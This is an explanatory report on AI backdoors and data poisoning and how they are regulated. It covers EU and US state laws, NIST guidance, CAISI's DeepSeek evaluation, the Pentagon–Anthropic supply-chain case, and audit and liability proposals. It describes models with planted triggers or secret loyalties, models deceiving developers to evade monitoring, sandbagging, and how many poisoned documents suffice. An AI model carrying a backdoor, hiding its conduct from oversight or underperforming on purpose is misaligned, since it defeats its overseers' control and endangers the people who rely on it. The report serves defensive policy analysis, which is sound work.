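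Suppose p is 5% and a is 50%. If the model is an agent with access to customer records and a successful attack would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $250,000. If the model only drafts text for a person to check and an attack would cost at most $100,000, the expected loss is at most $2,500. With these invented figures, a company that could replace the model for $50,000 should replace the agent but could keep the drafting tool.

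Limiting an agent's permissions can help even when no one knows the trigger. An operator can run the agent on an isolated computer with no stored passwords, block its internet access and require a person to approve every command that changes or sends data. Restricting what the agent reads also helps, since an attacker may place the trigger in a web page or a file.

These limits work best against obvious harmful actions, such as deleting files, and are much weaker against subtle errors in code or advice, which a reviewer may approve. A model that has not been cleared should therefore not do work that people cannot check properly. It also should not write training data, grade other models or review code for security.

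## What do laws, standards and governments require?

Few rules mention planted behaviour in AI models. Most of those that could apply to it call for developers to protect their models' weights and report serious harm, but let them decide whether to look for a backdoor. Some of the most relevant rules were not yet in force in December 2026.

### Standards and European law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the TrojAI tests, publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The latest edition cited here, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It covers the poisoning of predictive models, such as image classifiers, and of generative ones, such as language models.

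NIST offers the document as voluntary guidance and discusses the limits of some existing defences in it. When the previous edition came out in January 2024, co-author Alina Oprea said that an attacker could poison a model by controlling a few dozen training samples, and co-author Apostol Vassilev said that securing AI involved unsolved theoretical problems. The document's vocabulary helps customers and suppliers agree on what "poisoning" means in a contract, but it sets no pass mark for suppliers.

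Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or of pre-trained components used in the system. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the measures should suit the system's risks and context.

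This duty does not apply yet. Its original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those in products already covered by EU safety law.

When the EU AI Act's duty to address model poisoning applies, it will often fall on a company that cannot inspect the training data. For example, a firm that builds a hiring tool on a model from a public hub has to deal with the risk that someone poisoned the model, but only the model's publisher has the training data. The firm can compare hashes, run a scanner and limit what the tool may do. Whether that is enough depends on how the Act's words "where appropriate" are interpreted, which technical standards are supposed to make more precise. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte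 et al.) identifies shortcomings in the relevant article and offers its analysis to the people drafting those standards.

Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents, among other duties. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Its safety and security chapter covers insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves. Developers that sign it agree to run background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, and to check the training data for signs of tampering. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was hurt. These commitments come closer to a duty to look for poisoning than anything in the American state laws.

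### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only California's was in force in December 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firms Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

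| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
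| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

What developers have to report depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident". It is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, and in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, also has it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final Illinois law closely tracks the other two. Four kinds of event count:

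- Somebody gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

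A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

Applied to planted behaviour, the definition gives some odd results.

| What the developer discovers | Would it have to report this? |
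|---|---|
| An employee put a backdoor in the weights, but nobody has used it | No, because nobody was hurt |
| An intruder changed the weights, and a medical agent then gave a fatal dose | Yes |
| The model learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages, and someone died | Unclear, because the developer itself changed the weights by training on those pages |
| A backdoored agent stole $400 million | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the loss is below $1 billion |
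| A model with a secret loyalty hid its conduct from the developer's monitoring | Only if this materially increased catastrophic risk and did not emerge in a test designed to reveal it |

The last case is even harder if the principal is the company's own chief executive, because lawyers could dispute whether the model deceived "the developer". The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would not have counted either, because it did not change the weights and there were no reports of injuries.

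The narrow definition was at least partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. This spares developers and officials from handling many minor reports. But officials may learn of a planted backdoor only after somebody has been hurt, and by then the same attacker could have tampered with models at other companies.

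None of the three laws expressly requires anyone to search a model for backdoors. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders and outsiders. They choose the methods, but they then have to follow what they published. A company that promised to scan every model before release and didn't would be breaking the law. In New York, the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue, and at most $3 million for each later one.

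The Illinois audit is the first of its kind in a US state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as a yearly audit of compliance. Under the May draft, the auditor would see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer could require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and take no copies. The auditor might well find that one engineer could change the model's weights without approval, but a compliance audit need not include the model testing required to detect any harmful behaviour that engineer had inserted.

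Altered copies of open models could fall entirely outside these laws. Under the Illinois draft, a company that trained a model is not the developer of a version that an unconnected person has modified. That person counts as a frontier developer only if they meet the definition themselves. So there may be nobody who has to report a poisoned copy on a public hub.

### Suspicion of foreign models

Governments have been more willing to check other countries' models for tampering than to require their own companies to check for it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to assess the risks from adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors.

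CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models did.

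These faults are good reasons to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but they are not evidence of a backdoor, because they can all arise without tampering. Testing for a planted trigger would need other methods, such as trigger inversion.

In August 2025 China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about data poisoning, citing research in which false text making up 0.001% of the training data raised a model's harmful output by 7.2%. In its 2024 security requirements for generative AI, the country's cybersecurity standards committee had already told providers to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful.

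The 5% rule can keep out a bad website, but it does little against the deliberate poisoning that the ministry warned about. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to poison a model. In a source of 100 million documents, that would be 0.00025% of the total, and each one could look harmless.

Commercial rivalry makes all these official findings harder to interpret. A government that wants its companies to buy domestic models has a reason to describe foreign ones as dangerous, so outsiders need to see the tests as well as the conclusion.

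### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used a law about sabotage against Anthropic, an American developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and it formally did so on 3 March.

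The department relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, so as to spy on it, disrupt it or make it work less well. Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 procurement law, has similar wording but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and to manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it. A backdoor would fit either definition, but the courts had to decide whether the fear of one was enough.

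Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He thought the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on its restrictions, criticised the department in the press and questioned how the military had used its model.

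Anthropic replied that it had no way to do what Michael feared. Once the department has a model, the company cannot see the prompts, change the weights or switch the model off. The weights do not change by themselves, and to update the model, Anthropic must deliver a whole new one, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before use. The government did not dispute this evidence. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

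Anthropic's evidence is strong against the fear of remote control but weaker against the fear of a backdoor. A supplier can plant a backdoor before delivery and needs no access afterwards, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. Because this is true of every company that sells the department a model, the government needed a reason to suspect Anthropic more than the others. The reason it gave was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

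On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was not enough under section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a position a company takes openly on contract terms, and found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government's own conduct also weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude, and the day after the formal designation Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin also found that the department had not properly considered milder measures and that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. She held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and had denied the company due process, but the department remained free to choose another supplier.

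The government then argued that this ruling did not affect the second designation, because the two designations rested on different statutes and had different scopes and procedures (filing quoted by MLex, 2026). Two of the three appeal judges had already seemed sympathetic to the government at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

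The same two judges upheld the second designation on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security work, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

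The majority's approach suits a buyer who cannot test for what it fears. If a careful supplier could hide a backdoor from every scan, a military that waited for proof might get none until the backdoor was used. But the supplier cannot disprove the fear either, because no audit of the present model shows what the company might put in the next one. A government could therefore use the same argument against any developer it had fallen out with. If somebody independent of both sides held records of how a model was trained, a court would at least have some evidence to examine.

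### Proposals and their costs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, makes the broadest argument for new rules. Someone who seizes power normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might not refuse, especially if they were secretly loyal to the person giving the orders. The report therefore recommends that developers and governments audit models for secret loyalties, strengthen security inside AI companies and forbid models to help with a coup. Nobody is known to have built a model with a general loyalty, so the argument depends on how bad the outcome would be and how hard it would be to reverse. Sceptics can fairly reply that the measures would cost money now to guard against a danger that may never arise.

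There is a strong case for giving auditors access to a model's weights and data, because black-box tests miss so much. The results may still disappoint. In the UK sandbagging game, auditors had white-box access and still misjudged most of the models. Each auditor is also one more person who might steal or alter the weights, although a developer can reduce that risk by providing read-only access on its own premises. A clean audit could do harm if customers took it as proof that the model had no hidden harmful behaviour.

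Auditors can easily get the weights of open-weight models, because anyone can download them. Access to the training data is harder, since it may contain private or copyrighted material. Audits are also harder for small organisations to afford. An audit with an illustrative price of $500,000 would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, but half the budget of a research group with $1 million a year. Exempting small developers solves that problem but leaves out many of the models on public hubs.

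Other sensitive industries already commonly use background checks and two-person approval to guard against insiders. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can override security controls. A stricter rule could address this by preventing anyone, even the chief executive, from changing a model alone, and by sending the logs to the board or an outside body. This rule would slow urgent repairs, and the board would be a poor check if the chief executive controlled it. Strict vetting could exclude many foreign researchers, and a company could misuse close monitoring of its staff to find whistleblowers. Volunteers who build open models have no employer to vet them, but they can easily adopt two-person approval because many software projects already use it.

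Funded contests could pit teams that plant harmful behaviour in models against teams that try to detect it. TrojAI and the sandbagging game show that such contests can expose weaknesses that a method's designers missed. The US action plan also proposed a government hackathon to test AI systems for security flaws, among other things. The main expense is computing power, since the organisers need many clean and tampered models. Detectors may become too specialised to one contest, as some did in TrojAI, and the planting teams may produce better attacks for others to copy. Organisers can limit both problems by keeping some kinds of attack secret until the final round and publishing the detection results without the attack methods. Open-weight developers would probably benefit most, because they could use the resulting scanners without paying for the research.

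**Liability.** If suppliers had to pay for the damage a backdoor causes, they would have a reason to check their data and keep good records. The state laws do little to make them pay. New York's gives victims no new right to sue, and a developer may still argue that somebody else was responsible. A stronger law could make suppliers pay unless they showed they had taken reasonable care. Courts would then have to tell planted behaviour from accidents, and decide whether a developer should pay for damage caused by poisoned data that a stranger posted on the web.

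Open-weight developers have the most to lose from liability, because they cannot recall a model or control what others do to it. If they were liable for every altered copy, many would stop publishing, and customers would be left with closed models that outsiders cannot inspect. A fairer rule would hold a publisher liable only for files that match the hash it published, and only if it took too little care before release. Whoever altered a copy would be responsible for the alteration.

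A smaller change, and probably the least burdensome, would be for the states to require developers to report unauthorised changes to their models' weights even when no one has been hurt. The reports could be kept confidential to avoid revealing a trigger. Officials would have more reports to read, and companies would have to admit to some embarrassing break-ins. The law would need an exception for weights that a developer has released for others to modify, because otherwise every hobbyist's fine-tuned copy could count as an incident.
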